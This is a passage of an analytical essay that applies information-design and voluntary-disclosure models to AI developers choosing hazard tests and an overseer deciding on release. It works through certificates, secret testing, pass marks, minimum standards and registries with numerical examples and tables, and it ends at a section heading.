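The developer does best when it can commit to a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow study this setting with a prosecutor who chooses his investigation openly and cannot hide the result.

Suppose the developer designs a test that passes every safe model and a share *y* of hazardous ones. After a pass, the overseer's belief that the model is safe is

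0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*y*).

This is at least 0.8 when *y* is at most 7/12. With *y* = 7/12, the test passes 700 safe models and 175 hazardous ones out of every 1,000. The overseer permits the release of all 875, so the developer's chance of release is 0.875. With a test that caught every hazardous model, that chance would be 0.7.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the developer's best test has two general features, both of which appear in this example. First, the overseer is certain that a model is hazardous when it refuses release. If some safe models failed, the developer could pass them instead, which would win more releases and make a pass more convincing. Second, the overseer is only just willing to permit release after a pass. If a pass left its probability that the model is safe at 0.85, above the level it requires, the developer could let a few more hazardous models through without losing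 any releases.

They also give a geometric way to find the maximum. Plot the developer's reward against the overseer's belief. It is 0 below 0.8 and 1 from there up. A test with two possible results corresponds to a straight line between two points on this graph, and the developer's average reward is the height of the line above the prior. The best line runs from a belief of 0 and a reward of 0 to a belief of 0.8 and a reward of 1. Its height at 0.7 is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. (The small extra reward for confidence makes no difference if it is proportional to the overseer's belief, because that belief averages 0.7 whatever the test.)

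Commitment of this kind needs some backing, which varies from case to case in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019). US law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. A school's grading policy is public and covers many students, so employers can work out what a grade is worth. Kamenica also reports that the commitment model gives the same outcomes as one in which the sender publicly chooses how much to learn, privately sees the result, and then decides how much of it to prove. So the freedom to withhold results does not by itself hurt the overseer, provided the overseer can see how the developer investigates and the developer can prove whatever it finds.

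At the other extreme, the developer investigates in secret and cannot prove what it finds. It would claim a pass whatever the result, so the overseer learns nothing from the claim, keeps its belief at 0.7 and refuses release. The chance of release falls from 0.875 to zero. Escudé shows that secret learning never benefits a sender who can make any claim without proof or penalty, for any prior and any reward that never falls as the receiver's belief rises.

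### What the developer is able to prove

Escudé's model covers these two extremes and most of what lies between them. It has four parts.

- The model is either safe or hazardous, and both sides start with the same prior.
- The developer chooses an investigation, at no cost and with no restriction on its design. The overseer sees neither the choice nor the result.
- The investigation leaves the developer with a private belief *s*, its own probability that the model is safe. It must then send one message from a set *M*(*s*), which contains everything that a developer with that belief is able to say. Both sides know these sets.
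- The developer's reward depends on the overseer's belief after the message, and never falls as that belief rises.

An investigation can leave the developer with any set of beliefs that averages 0.7. For example, it might sort the 1,000 models into one group that is 90 per cent safe and another that is entirely hazardous, or it might leave them unsorted.

The sets *M*(*s*) describe how verifiable the developer's claims are. If every developer can send every message, messages prove nothing by themselves, and economists call this cheap talk. If a developer with belief *s* can send only the message "*s*", it is under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose. If it can send either "*s*" or nothing, it can prove exactly what it found but may stay silent. Partial verifiability covers the cases in between, where a developer with one belief can always pass for a developer with another. A rating agency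 that awards broad grades creates partial verifiability, because two developers with different evidence can receive the same grade.

A reputable body could certify, on request, that a developer's evidence puts the probability of safety, *s*, at 0.9 or higher. A developer with *s* of at least 0.9 can show the certificate or stay silent, while one with a lower *s* can only stay silent. The certificate proves that *s* is at least 0.9 but doesn't show its exact value.

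### Why a certificate comes to mean the least it can mean

Suppose the overseer expects a fairly careful investigation. It thinks developers end up either at 0.95 and show the certificate, or at 0.3 and stay silent. It permits release after a certificate and refuses it after silence.

For any investigation that ends at a low belief *a* or a high belief *b*, the two must average to the prior, so the chance of ending at *b* is

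(0.7 − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.95, the chance of getting the certificate is 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. If the developer relaxes the investigation so that a favourable result is worth only 0.9, the result still qualifies for the certificate. The overseer cannot see the change, so it still permits release. The chance of getting the certificate rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Escudé describes this as worsening the meaning of a message without the receiver noticing. The developer will keep relaxing the investigation until the certificate means exactly 0.9, and will stop there because weaker evidence would not earn it.

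The developer also has an incentive to investigate unpromising cases more closely. If a silent developer's model is safe with probability *a* = 0.3, some safe models are going without a certificate, and closer investigation would let the developer find and certify them. Lowering *a* from 0.3 to 0 raises the chance of a certificate to 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. A silent developer is then certain that its model is hazardous.

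The overseer can reproduce this reasoning, so it reads each message as coming from the lowest belief that could have produced it, which is 0.9 for the certificate and 0 for silence. Escudé calls this maximal scepticism. Milgrom's buyer is just as sceptical, but only because sellers with better evidence have already shown it, whereas here the developer never produces better evidence than the certificate requires.

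The overseer's maximal scepticism is also accurate. Every developer that shows the certificate has a belief of exactly 0.9, and every developer that stays silent has a belief of exactly 0, so the overseer ends up with the same belief as the developer. If developers with different beliefs sent the same message, some of them could have done better by relaxing or refocusing their investigation.

In the resulting equilibrium, 778 of every 1,000 models get a certificate and are released, and 78 of those are hazardous. The developer could have identified the hazardous models at no cost, but it chose an investigation that would not identify them. Neither the developer nor the overseer knows which certified models are hazardous.

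In Escudé's own example, the receiver has three possible responses, which changes what evidence the sender looks for. Applied here, suppose a model is safe with probability 0.25. The developer earns 1 from a limited release, which requires the overseer to believe the model is safe with probability at least 0.4, and 3 from a full release, which requires at least 0.8. With a public test, the developer would aim to raise that belief to exactly 0.8 and would earn 0.94 on average. If it tests in secret and can prove only that the probability is at least 0.5, it aims for 0.5, gets a limited release half the time and earns 0.5 on average. It never looks for evidence strong enough to justify a full release, because the overseer would not believe that it had any. If it can also prove a probability of 0.9, it aims for that instead and earns 0.83 on average.

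### What the argument depends on

Escudé's condition is that the developer must have at least one message that, even when read as sceptically as possible, gives it a strictly higher reward than it would get at the prior. When the threshold is 0.8, a certificate for 0.9 meets this condition but one for 0.75 does not (leaving aside the small reward for confidence), and the overseer never permits release on the weaker certificate. If it did, the developer would relax its investigation until the certificate meant 0.75, and the overseer would then want to refuse. A developer could therefore hold evidence that supports 0.95 and still be refused because it could prove no more than 0.75.

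When the condition holds, every equilibrium has the three properties just described: messages come only from the lowest belief able to send them, the overseer is maximally sceptical, and the overseer learns everything the developer has found. The 2024 version proved the result only under this condition. The published version extends it to any equilibrium in which the overseer's conclusions affect the developer's reward. When the condition fails, there is always an equilibrium in which the developer learns nothing and says nothing informative, and no other equilibrium gives the developer a higher reward.

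The argument also assumes that the developer can adjust its investigation freely. DeMarzo and colleagues limit the seller to certain tests, each of which may produce no result, so silence always has a possible innocent explanation, as in the first section. When the developer can learn whatever it likes for free, ignorance is always a choice and doesn't excuse silence. Escudé shows that if the sender's reward is proportional to the receiver's belief, silence then reduces that belief to zero. A developer with limited staff or computing power falls between these two cases.

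There must also be only two states, and the sender must always prefer a higher belief. Under these conditions, weakening the meaning of a favourable message never makes that message less likely. Escudé notes that this can fail without them. A developer that worries about several hazards may not fit. A developer that bears the loss *D* from the previous section does not fit, because its reward depends on whether the model is actually hazardous as well as on what the overseer believes.

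Escudé's model assumes that what a developer can prove depends only on its final belief. This assumption seems the hardest to satisfy in practice. It implies that the developer cannot prove how it investigated, which is realistic, but also that a developer that has found its AI model hazardous cannot show a certificate it earned before the discovery. Certificates usually attach to a particular test and not to everything the developer knows, so a developer might pass a lenient test, run a stricter one in private, discover a hazard and still present the first result.

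Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, a draft marked preliminary, studies almost exactly this possibility. A sender runs as many experiments as it likes, one after another. If it reveals a result, it must also reveal all the earlier ones, but it can hide any later ones. Lou's example is a professor who wants a raise from a dean. The professor's research is good with probability 0.2. The dean gives a small raise once that probability reaches 0.4 and a big one at 0.8, and the professor values these at 1 and 1.2. If the dean could see every experiment, the professor would choose one that reaches 0.4 half the time. When experiments are private, a professor with a favourable result has a reason to run a second, conclusive one. He shows both results and gets the big raise if it goes well, and otherwise shows only the first and hopes for the small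 raise. The dean foresees this and stops trusting the first result by itself. The professor's best option is then an experiment that can earn the big raise on its own, because further learning cannot help him after that. By the probabilities in the example, this experiment succeeds only a quarter of the time, compared with half for the public one.

Lou calls a belief "additional-learning-proof" if the sender could not gain by secretly learning more and revealing only good news. When there are two possible states, being certain of either one always qualifies. Any other belief qualifies only if the sender already does at least as well under it as under certainty.

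In the running example, this condition makes the small reward for confidence important. If the developer cares only about release, a result of 0.8 earns as much as certainty, so it has no reason to look further, and the benchmark of 875 releases still holds. If certainty is worth even slightly more, a developer at 0.8 will run another test in the hope of a better result. The overseer then distrusts any result short of proof, and in the only remaining equilibrium the developer learns the truth about every model, with 700 safe releases and no hazardous ones. This assumes that testing is free, as it is in Lou's model. If a further test cost more than the extra confidence was worth, the developer would stop at 0.8 and its ignorance would be credible again. Selective ignorance therefore depends on the overseer having some reason to believe that the developer stopped looking, such as a certifier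 that examines everything the developer knows, or a testing cost that outweighs the benefit of looking further.

### When more proof helps the developer

Escudé compares kinds of verifiability by listing the beliefs that a developer can distinguish from every lower belief with a single message. With the 0.9 certificate, the list is 0 and 0.9. In an equilibrium where its evidence matters, a developer can end up only at beliefs on the list, so a longer list gives it more investigations to choose from.

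The sender does at least as well under one arrangement as under another if the first arrangement's list includes everything on the second's, provided the sender could already prove news better than the prior. If the first list leaves out anything on the second, the sender does strictly worse under the first arrangement for some rewards and priors.

A finer grading scale can lead a developer to find out less, even though it gives the overseer more information about each grade. Suppose a rating agency gives an A for a probability of safety of 0.9 or more, a B for 0.6 to 0.9 and a C for anything lower. The overseer reads a B as 0.6 and refuses release, so the developer aims for an A and gets 778 releases. If the agency splits the B grade at 0.8, the overseer reads an upper B as 0.8 and permits release. The developer then switches to the weaker investigation that just earns an upper B, and releases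 rise to 875, of which 175 are hazardous.

A stricter certificate does not mean more verifiability. Certificates for 0.8 and 0.9 produce different lists, neither of which contains the other, and the developer's preference between them depends on the threshold. It prefers the weaker certificate when the threshold is 0.8, but that certificate would be useless to it at a threshold of 0.85.

The developer does best when every belief is on the list, so that it can always prove its evidence is at least as good as what it found. Its average reward is then exactly what it would have been with a public test, for any prior and any reward of the kind Escudé allows. In this sense, more verifiable claims act like more commitment power. A public test helps a developer because the overseer knows how strong the evidence from a pass is. Verifiable results give the same assurance after the test, because the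 developer cannot secretly weaken the test and still claim the same result. A developer with every belief on the list would do equally well under a duty to disclose everything it found.

### When more proof hurts the developer

If the overseer would permit release without evidence, however, a developer can be worse off when it is able to prove more. In Escudé's example, the prior is 0.5, and the sender's reward is 2 if the receiver's belief is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or higher. A sender that can prove nothing learns nothing and receives 2. If it becomes able to prove a probability of 0.9, its average reward falls to 5/3, because the receiver now expects it to look for the proof and interprets any claim of ignorance as a failed search.

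The same thing happens in the running example with a threshold of 0.5. When nobody can prove anything, the overseer's confidence stays at 0.7 and it releases all 1,000 models. Once a certificate for 0.9 exists, the small reward for confidence leads developers to seek it, the overseer infers from silence that a model is hazardous, and only 778 models are released. A developer would therefore prefer that no credible certification existed, even though certification is free and optional. But if developers cared only about release, or if investigating cost more than the extra confidence was worth, there would again be an equilibrium in which nobody investigates.

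A developer that can prove more than this one certificate avoids the trap. Suppose it can prove any result exactly, but cannot prove that it has no result. The overseer treats silence as bad news and refuses release. The developer then runs a token investigation that ends at either 0.65 or 0.75 and publishes whichever it gets. Both are above the 0.5 threshold, so all 1,000 models are released, including 300 hazardous ones. In the previous section, the overseer's suspicion of silence was enough to make the developer test properly because the only test available was conclusive. When the developer can choose how thorough the test is, that suspicion only ensures that the developer gets some result to publish.

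### Which claims an overseer should be willing to check

The best arrangement for the overseer is nearly the opposite of the best one for the developer. Escudé proves that the sender always learns and reveals the whole truth if and only if the list contains just 0 and 1. The receiver then gives credit for conclusive proof of good news and treats anything weaker as unverifiable. The sender can gain only by finding conclusive proof as often as possible, which requires finding out which cases are bad. The result holds only if the sender gains something from certainty, which at a threshold of 0.5 again depends on the small reward for confidence.

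The table applies these results to the running example. Each safe release is worth 1 to the overseer. The threshold determines the loss from a hazardous release, because the overseer must be indifferent at the threshold. The loss is 4 when the threshold is 0.8 and 1 when it is 0.5. The small reward for confidence applies throughout.

| What the developer can prove | Released at threshold 0.8 (of these, unsafe) | Value to overseer | Released at threshold 0.5 (of these, unsafe) | Value to overseer |
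|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (0) | 0 | 1,000 (300) | 400 |
| Probability of at least 0.75 | 0 (0) | 0 | 933 (233) | 467 |
| Probability of at least 0.8 | 875 (175) | 0 | 875 (175) | 525 |
| Probability of at least 0.9 | 778 (78) | 389 | 778 (78) | 622 |
| Only that the model is certainly safe | 700 (0) | 700 | 700 (0) | 700 |
| Any result exactly | 875 (175) | 0 | 1,000 (300) | 400 |

At either threshold, an overseer who can verify everything is no better off than one who can verify nothing. When the developer can prove any result, it picks the investigation that suits it best, and the overseer's ability to verify results only makes that choice credible.

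An overseer following Escudé's rule has to ignore good evidence that is not conclusive. A developer with proof that its model is safe with probability 0.9 has cleared the threshold of 0.8, and an overseer that looked at the proof would want to permit release. Escudé therefore describes the rule as a commitment to check only claims of conclusive good news. If the overseer made exceptions, developers would soon stop looking for evidence any better than the exceptions required.

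The rule also seems to demand something no hazard evaluation can provide, since no test proves that an AI model is safe. For a similar difficulty, Kamenica suggests redefining the unknown state as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out. The overseer would then give credit only for passing the best available evaluation. Suppose that evaluation would put a model's probability of being safe at either 0.95 or 0.1. If the overseer requires a pass on that evaluation, developers run it in full, and 706 of 1,000 models get released, including 35 hazardous ones. If the overseer accepts any evidence that puts the probability at 0.8 or higher, developers run a weaker evaluation, and 857 get released, including 171 hazardous ones. To apply the rule, the overseer must know what the best available evaluation is, and the developer may be the only party that does.

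### What the absence of deception leaves open

In all of these equilibria, the developer reveals everything it has found, so the overseer has no false beliefs about those findings, unlike in the first section, where developers could hide bad results. However, this does not establish that the developer's models are safe.

An overseer can be fully informed about those discoveries and gain nothing from them. When its threshold and the certificate are both 0.8, it is indifferent about every release it permits, because its gain from the 700 safe releases exactly equals its loss from the 175 hazardous ones. It would do equally well by refusing every model without reading the evidence, so the developer gets the entire benefit of the investigation.

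A rational overseer cannot end up worse off with evidence than without it, as long as its threshold reflects the full harm of a hazardous release. People whose interests the threshold leaves out have no such protection. If a hazardous release does six times as much harm as a safe one does good, but the overseer counts only four times as much, the same 875 releases leave society 350 units worse off than refusing them all. The availability of credible evidence has then made society worse off, even though no one misled the overseer about what the developer found.

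Rules against lying still matter even when nobody lies. Escudé notes that the sender's ability to misreport shapes what it chooses to learn, even though it never misreports in equilibrium. Without the certifier's checks, the certificate would prove nothing, and the developer would investigate differently or not at all. The result also relies on an overseer that knows what each message can prove and assumes the worst. An overseer that took a certificate for "0.9 or higher" to mean 0.95 would believe that 39 of the 778 certified models were hazardous, when the true number is 78.

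Selective ignorance also leaves little for a court to find, because the developer stopped investigating before it could produce an unfavourable result or a report to suppress. A penalty for concealing known hazards would not apply to any of the 78 hazardous releases.

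## What kind of test will a developer choose?

In Escudé's model, the developer can design any investigation, and it always produces a usable result. Real developers have to choose among the tests that exist, and some of those end without a usable result. DeMarzo and colleagues give the example of a technology firm that tests a prototype before it looks for investors. A simple prototype will almost certainly produce a result in time but may reveal little, while a more elaborate one would reveal more but may not be ready when the firm needs the money.

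In their model, a developer picks one test in secret, learns whether it produced a result, and decides whether to publish. A published result also shows the overseer which test it came from. If the developer publishes nothing, the overseer can't be sure which test the developer ran or whether it produced a result.

For now there is no release threshold. The developer's reward is the probability the overseer assigns to its model being safe, which economists call a payoff linear in belief.

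### Why the developer picks the test that makes silence look worst

Suppose a developer can choose between two free tests. When they work, both settle whether the model is safe, but one returns no result half the time and the other returns none a tenth of the time. If the developer reported nothing and the overseer knew which test it had run, the overseer would put the probability that the model is safe at 0.54 for the unreliable test and 0.19 for the reliable one. This probability is the test's silence value.

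If the overseer could see which test the developer chose, the developer would not care which it used, because the overseer's belief would average 0.7 either way. When the choice is secret, the developer's average reward depends on both the test it uses and the test the overseer expects it to use.

| | Overseer expects the unreliable test | Overseer expects the reliable test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the unreliable test | 0.70 | 0.47 |
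| Developer runs the reliable test | 0.83 | 0.70 |

A developer that switches to the reliable test without the overseer noticing earns the 0.83 on average. It gets a good result with probability 0.63 and earns 1. Otherwise it stays silent and earns 0.54, because the overseer still thinks that silence probably means a failed test. The overseer can work out that developers would switch, so it cannot keep expecting the unreliable test. In equilibrium, developers run the reliable test and the overseer treats silence harshly.

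DeMarzo and colleagues prove that, from any set of tests, the developer chooses the one with the lowest silence value. They call this the minimum principle. If the overseer expected a test with a higher silence value, the developer could secretly run the lowest-value test instead, and the overseer would still assign the higher value to its silence. The developer's gain would be the chance of staying silent multiplied by the difference between the two values, here 0.37 × 0.35, or 0.13.

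The same principle determines which results the developer hides. In the first section, the graded evaluation worked half the time and had four equally likely results (1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4). Developers hid the lowest two, which put the overseer's belief after silence at 0.63. Hiding only the lowest would have put it at 0.64, and hiding the lowest three at 0.66. DeMarzo and colleagues regard this as a broader version of unravelling, since the overseer again interprets silence as unfavourably as the developer's options allow.

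Developers will pay for this testing even though they gain nothing from it on average. If the reliable test is the only one available and the overseer expects everyone to run it, a developer that skips it earns 0.19 instead of 0.7, so it would pay up to 0.51 for the test. If the test costs less than 0.19, testing is the only equilibrium. If it costs between 0.19 and 0.51, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody tests and the overseer's belief stays at 0.7.

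A developer may even choose the more expensive of two tests and end up worse off. Suppose the unreliable test is free and the reliable one costs 0.1. The developer would still gain by secretly switching to the reliable test, so the overseer expects it to switch, and the developer ends up with 0.6 after paying for the test. It would have had 0.7 if it could have proved it would use the free one.

### Whether the better test informs the overseer

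DeMarzo and colleagues show that if one test works whenever another does, and its results are at least as informative, its silence value is no higher than the other's. Secret choice therefore pushes developers towards reliable and accurate tests. The overseer does not necessarily learn more, because a developer with better information also has better information to hide. Where people can make any claim without proof, limiting what the speaker knows can make communication more informative.

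Lichtig and Weksler (2023) prove in *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games* that when a sender's hard evidence becomes more informative, the receiver (here, the overseer) does at least as well in equilibrium. They assume that a sender with nothing to gain from hiding evidence will reveal it.

Their proof starts with an overseer that can promise in advance how it will respond to each report. If the developer's evidence becomes more precise, this overseer could promise to respond as though it had not, and so do no worse than before. An earlier theorem by Hart, Kremer and Perry shows that an overseer gains nothing from the ability to make promises in games of this kind. More precise evidence therefore also leaves the overseer no worse off in the ordinary equilibrium, where it cannot make promises.

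Suppose the available tests all work equally often and differ only in how informative they are, and that of any two tests, one is more informative in every respect. The developer then picks the most informative test. Lichtig and Weksler show that this is also the best choice for the overseer.

More frequent evidence, by contrast, can make an overseer's estimates worse. In an example from Lichtig and Weksler, quality is equally likely to be 0, 6 or 7, and the receiver (here the overseer) wants an estimate that matches it. Suppose models of quality 6 and 7 can earn a certificate, and those of quality 7 can also prove their exact quality. If models of quality 0 cannot earn the certificate, the overseer reads it as 6 and gets every estimate right. If they can, their developers will show it, and the overseer will read it as 3, halfway between 0 and 6. Lichtig and Weksler prove that more frequent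 evidence cannot make the estimates worse if the chance of obtaining each piece is independent of quality and of the other pieces.

A test's overall failure rate can mislead for a related reason. A test might always return a result for a safe model and never return one for a hazardous model. If it fails 30 per cent of the time, its silence value is still zero, because silence occurs only when the model is hazardous. A developer choosing in secret would prefer it to the test that fails 10 per cent of the time.

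The minimum principle also doesn't guarantee a good choice when one test is more reliable and another more accurate. The conclusive test that works half the time has a silence value of 0.54. The graded evaluation, if it works nine times in ten, has a silence value of 0.49, so the developer chooses it. Yet the overseer would learn more from the conclusive test. One measure of this is the average squared gap between the overseer's belief and the truth, counting a safe model as 1 and a hazardous one as 0. The conclusive test reduces that gap by 23 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the graded evaluation.

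### Why a bare pass is enough, and too easy to get

When the graded evaluation works nine times in ten, developers publish results of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and hide 0.4. If a testing company replaced the three published grades with a single pass, the overseer would take a pass to mean 0.8, the average of the three. Developers would hide the same results as before, so the overseer would still take silence to mean 0.49, and the developers' average reward would still be 0.7.

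DeMarzo and colleagues show that every test has a pass/fail version with the same silence value and a pass mark equal to that value. A developer therefore gains nothing from a more detailed result, and will use the pass/fail version if it is slightly cheaper or slightly more likely to work. DeMarzo and colleagues expect simple certificates to dominate a market in which sellers decide what information to provide.

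These certificates are also too easy to earn. A model with a result of 0.6 passes, and the overseer then treats it as a 0.8. If it had failed, the overseer would have treated it as a 0.49, which is closer to the truth. DeMarzo and colleagues calculate that the most informative pass mark is halfway between the value the overseer assigns to a model that passes and the value it assigns when the developer discloses nothing. They prove that this mark is always higher than the one developers choose.

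In the example, the better pass mark is 0.8. The overseer's estimate is then 0.9 after a pass and 0.54 after silence. The squared gap between the estimate and the truth falls by 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under the easier mark. But developers will not adopt the stricter mark voluntarily, because if the overseer expected it, a developer could secretly run the easier test and raise its average reward from 0.70 to 0.71.

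A regulator can prevent this by refusing to recognise any certificate below a minimum standard. Developers then choose the lowest pass mark still allowed, because that test has the lowest silence value of those permitted. The standard would need to cover more than the pass mark, since a developer can also make a test easier in other ways, for instance by running it only after adding safeguards to the model.

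When testing is expensive, raising the minimum standard slightly still makes the market better informed. DeMarzo and colleagues give an example in which half of all assets are good, a good asset is worth 1, and the average seller would have to spend 0.2 on a test. About 47 per cent of sellers take the test and receive 0.57 on average, while a seller that discloses nothing receives 0.44. Sellers that can test cheaply gain at the expense of the others. A slightly higher standard makes testing a little less attractive, so fewer sellers pay for it, but the improvement in the test outweighs the small loss of participants. A large increase is not guaranteed to make the market better informed.

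A single outside company that designs the test and charges for it sets a higher pass mark than sellers would. It also tests fewer sellers, 30 per cent in the same example, because it charges a fee on top of the cost of the test. If a regulator imposed an even higher standard, the company might raise its fee and test fewer sellers still, which could cancel some of the benefit.

Developers that already have good reason to think their models are safe may choose a harder test than others do. DeMarzo and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which confident sellers do this to distinguish themselves, while the rest follow the minimum principle. Choosing an easy test then reveals a lack of confidence, even when the developer passes it.

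### When the developer does not know what the overseer will accept

Few overseers give rewards in proportion to their confidence. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2022) studies a receiver that accepts or rejects a project using a threshold the sender does not know. The sender knows only which thresholds are likely, and the most likely one is above the project's average quality. As the receiver's opinion of the project improves, the project's chance of acceptance therefore rises slowly at first, steeply around the most likely threshold, and slowly again above it.

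Quality can take any value from 0 to 1 in this model. The developer can design any test at no cost, and the test produces evidence with a fixed probability, which Shishkin calls its reliability. The developer can hide any evidence the test produces.

Before testing, the developer wants the overseer to receive detailed information about weak models, because a mediocre one might still meet a lenient threshold. But once the developer has a bad result, it prefers not to disclose it. It wants less detail about strong models, because giving good and very good models the same grade helps the good ones more than it hurts the very good ones. When reliability is high, the developer therefore uses a test that gives the weakest models a fail, those in the middle an exact grade, and the strongest a single pass. When reliability is low, it drops the exact grades and uses a simple pass/fail test.

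Here the developer strictly prefers the pass/fail test, whereas with linear payoffs a more detailed test was just as good. The pass mark also depends on whether the overseer can see which test a silent developer chose. The table shows the pass marks for Shishkin's illustrative case, in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the most likely threshold is 0.6.

| Reliability | Pass mark when the choice of test is visible | Pass mark when it is secret |
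|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At a reliability of 0.9, the test also reveals the exact quality of models between 0.24 and 0.35.

When the overseer can see which test the developer chose, a more reliable test has a higher pass mark. A developer whose test often fails to produce evidence has few chances to show a pass, so it makes passing easier. The relationship reverses when the choice is secret. A developer that fails can stay silent, and silence draws less suspicion when tests often produce nothing, so the developer can set a hard test and hope for a more impressive pass. As tests become more reliable, the overseer grows more suspicious of silence and failing hurts the developer more, so it lowers the pass mark.

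Letting the overseer see how the developer tests can therefore result in an easier test, because the developer can then commit to a test and will choose one that suits it. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) also finds that the receiver is worse off when the sender acquires evidence openly, although through a different mechanism.

### What a known release threshold changes

If the developer knows the threshold exactly, its reward jumps there from almost nothing to almost everything. DeMarzo and colleagues consider curved rewards but not a jump. They find that a developer chooses an easier pass mark if each gain in confidence is worth less to it than the last, and a harder one if each is worth more. A reward with a jump has both features, so neither finding applies directly.

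With a threshold of 0.8, the overseer refuses every silent developer, so the chance of release is 0.35 with the unreliable conclusive test and 0.63 with the reliable one. The developer prefers the reliable test whether or not the overseer can see its choice.

With a threshold of 0.5, a visible choice leads to the opposite result. If the developer openly runs the unreliable test, the overseer's belief after silence is 0.54, so it releases every model, including 300 hazardous ones per 1,000. The developer would choose this test because it often fails. If the choice is secret, the small reward for confidence makes the developer switch to the reliable test. The overseer then refuses silent developers and releases 630 models, all of them safe. But if the reliable test costs more than the extra confidence is worth, or the developer cares only about release, developers can keep using the unreliable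 test even when the choice is secret.

Shishkin notes a similar limit. The sender's test conveys nothing when the sender is nearly certain of the threshold and its most likely value is no higher than the average quality.

A threshold also changes the case for a minimum standard. Suppose the only tests are the easy and strict pass/fail versions of the graded evaluation, each of which works nine times in ten. Developers use the easy test unless a minimum standard requires the strict one. As before, the overseer gains 1 from a safe release, and loses 4 from a hazardous one if the threshold is 0.8 or 1 if the threshold is 0.5.

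| | Easy pass mark (0.6) | Minimum standard (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after a pass | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Belief after silence | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Released per 1,000 at threshold 0.8 (of these, unsafe) | 675 (135) | 450 (45) |
| Value to overseer | 0 | 225 |
| Released per 1,000 at threshold 0.5 (of these, unsafe) | 675 (135) | 1,000 (300) |
| Value to overseer | 405 | 400 |

At the higher threshold, the standard works as its supporters would hope, because the stricter test removes most of the hazardous releases. An easy pass is worth exactly 0.8, just enough for release, so the overseer gains nothing from relying on it. An overseer with a threshold of 0.85 would not need the standard, because it would refuse models with an easy pass and developers would have to use the stricter test anyway.

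At the lower threshold, the stricter standard more than doubles the number of hazardous releases. Models with a result of 0.6 no longer pass, so they join the group whose developers publish nothing and raise its average from 0.49 to 0.54. That average is above the threshold, so the overseer permits the release of the whole group, including models with a result of 0.4. The stricter certificate is more informative, but developers can now release their models without it. The overseer would do even worse if it refused every developer without a certificate. It would turn away 295 safe models to avoid 255 hazardous ones, and the 450 it still released would be worth only 360 to it, less than it gets in either column of the table.

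## Do monitoring and fines lead to more testing or less?

An overseer that distrusts a developer's silence can make testing visible, for example through a public registry like those in which drug companies must record their clinical trials. It can also inspect developers that report nothing and fine those it catches hiding a result. Either measure makes bad results harder to hide, but it can also make developers less willing to run tests that might produce them.

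### Testing in public and in private

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compares the two for a developer that partly shares the overseer's concern about safety. Each side has a safety standard, the lowest probability of safety at which it wants the model released. The overseer's standard is its release threshold. The developer's is lower but above zero, so it would rather not release a model it knows is hazardous. If the developer gains 1 from any release and loses *D* when the released model is hazardous, as in the earlier discussion of liability, its standard is 1 − 1/*D*. For example, a developer with a *D* of 1.25 has a standard of 0.2.

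The developer can run free tests, one after another, until a deadline, when the overseer decides. At any moment the testing may produce a conclusive result that settles whether the model is safe. Suppose that the prior is 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and the deadline is at time 3. Results arrive at random, at an average rate of 1 per unit of time if the model is safe and 0.5 if it is hazardous. Since safe models tend to produce results sooner, a long wait is mildly bad news. After time *t* without a result, the odds that the model is safe are

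(0.7 / 0.3) × e^(−0.5*t*).

These odds start at 2.33 and fall to 1, a probability of 0.5, at time 1.69. By the deadline, the probability of safety is 0.34.

Suppose first that the overseer sees every test and its outcome. Until time 1.69, the developer risks nothing by testing, because the overseer would permit release even without a result. By then, out of 1,000 models, tests have proved 571 safe and 171 hazardous. Half of the remaining 257 are safe, and the overseer will allow all 257 to be released if the developer stops testing at that point. If the developer continues to the deadline, it will prove some of them safe and some hazardous, but about 100 will remain unresolved. The overseer will block their release because only 34 per cent of them are safe.

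By continuing to test, the developer therefore gives up 35 safe releases and avoids 129 hazardous ones, each of which would have made it worse off by *D* − 1. It continues only if 129(*D* − 1) is more than 35, which requires a *D* above 1.27 or, equivalently, a standard above about 0.21. A developer with a lower standard stops at time 1.69, even though further tests are free and would reveal hazards it would want to know about.

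When testing is hidden, the overseer sees only what the developer chooses to disclose. In the developer's best equilibrium, the developer tests until it gets a result or reaches the deadline, and discloses a result only if it proves the model hazardous, in which case both sides want to stop the release. Developers stay silent about the other 767 models, of which 700 are safe. After silence, the overseer therefore believes the model is safe with probability 0.91 and permits release.

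The table shows the result for three developers. As before, an overseer with a threshold of 0.5 gains 1 from each safe release and loses 1 from each hazardous one.

| Developer's own standard | Released per 1,000 when testing is public (of these, unsafe) | Value to overseer | Released when testing is hidden (of these, unsafe) | Value to overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 829 (129) | 571 | 767 (67) | 633 |
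| 0.3 | 665 (0) | 665 | 767 (67) | 633 |
| 0.4 | 665 (0) | 665 | 665 (0) | 665 |

With a standard of 0.2, both the developer and the overseer gain from secrecy. The developer keeps testing because it can now release the unresolved models, and the extra tests expose another 62 hazardous models that neither side wants released. With a standard of 0.3, the developer would have tested until the deadline even in public, so secrecy only lets it release unresolved models that the overseer would have refused. With a standard of 0.4, the developer agrees with the overseer that unresolved models should stay off the market, so secrecy changes nothing.

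Secrecy also hurts an overseer that starts out inclined to refuse. With a threshold of 0.8, the developer has no release to lose by testing, so it tests in public until the deadline, however low its own standard is. If the developer can test in private instead and its standard is below 0.34, the overseer again permits 67 hazardous releases. Each now counts as a loss of 4 for the overseer, and the value of its decisions falls from 665 to 432.

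Herresthal applies the argument to studies of drugs already on sale. Without a registry, a company can study its drug privately and withdraw it if it fails the company's own standard. With a registry, the company may fear a result bad enough for the regulator to withdraw the drug but not bad enough for the company to want that. It then avoids the study, and nobody finds out whether the drug has a serious problem. On this account, a registry improves decisions when the company and the regulator have similar standards, but harms both parties when those standards are far apart.

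### What the case for secrecy depends on

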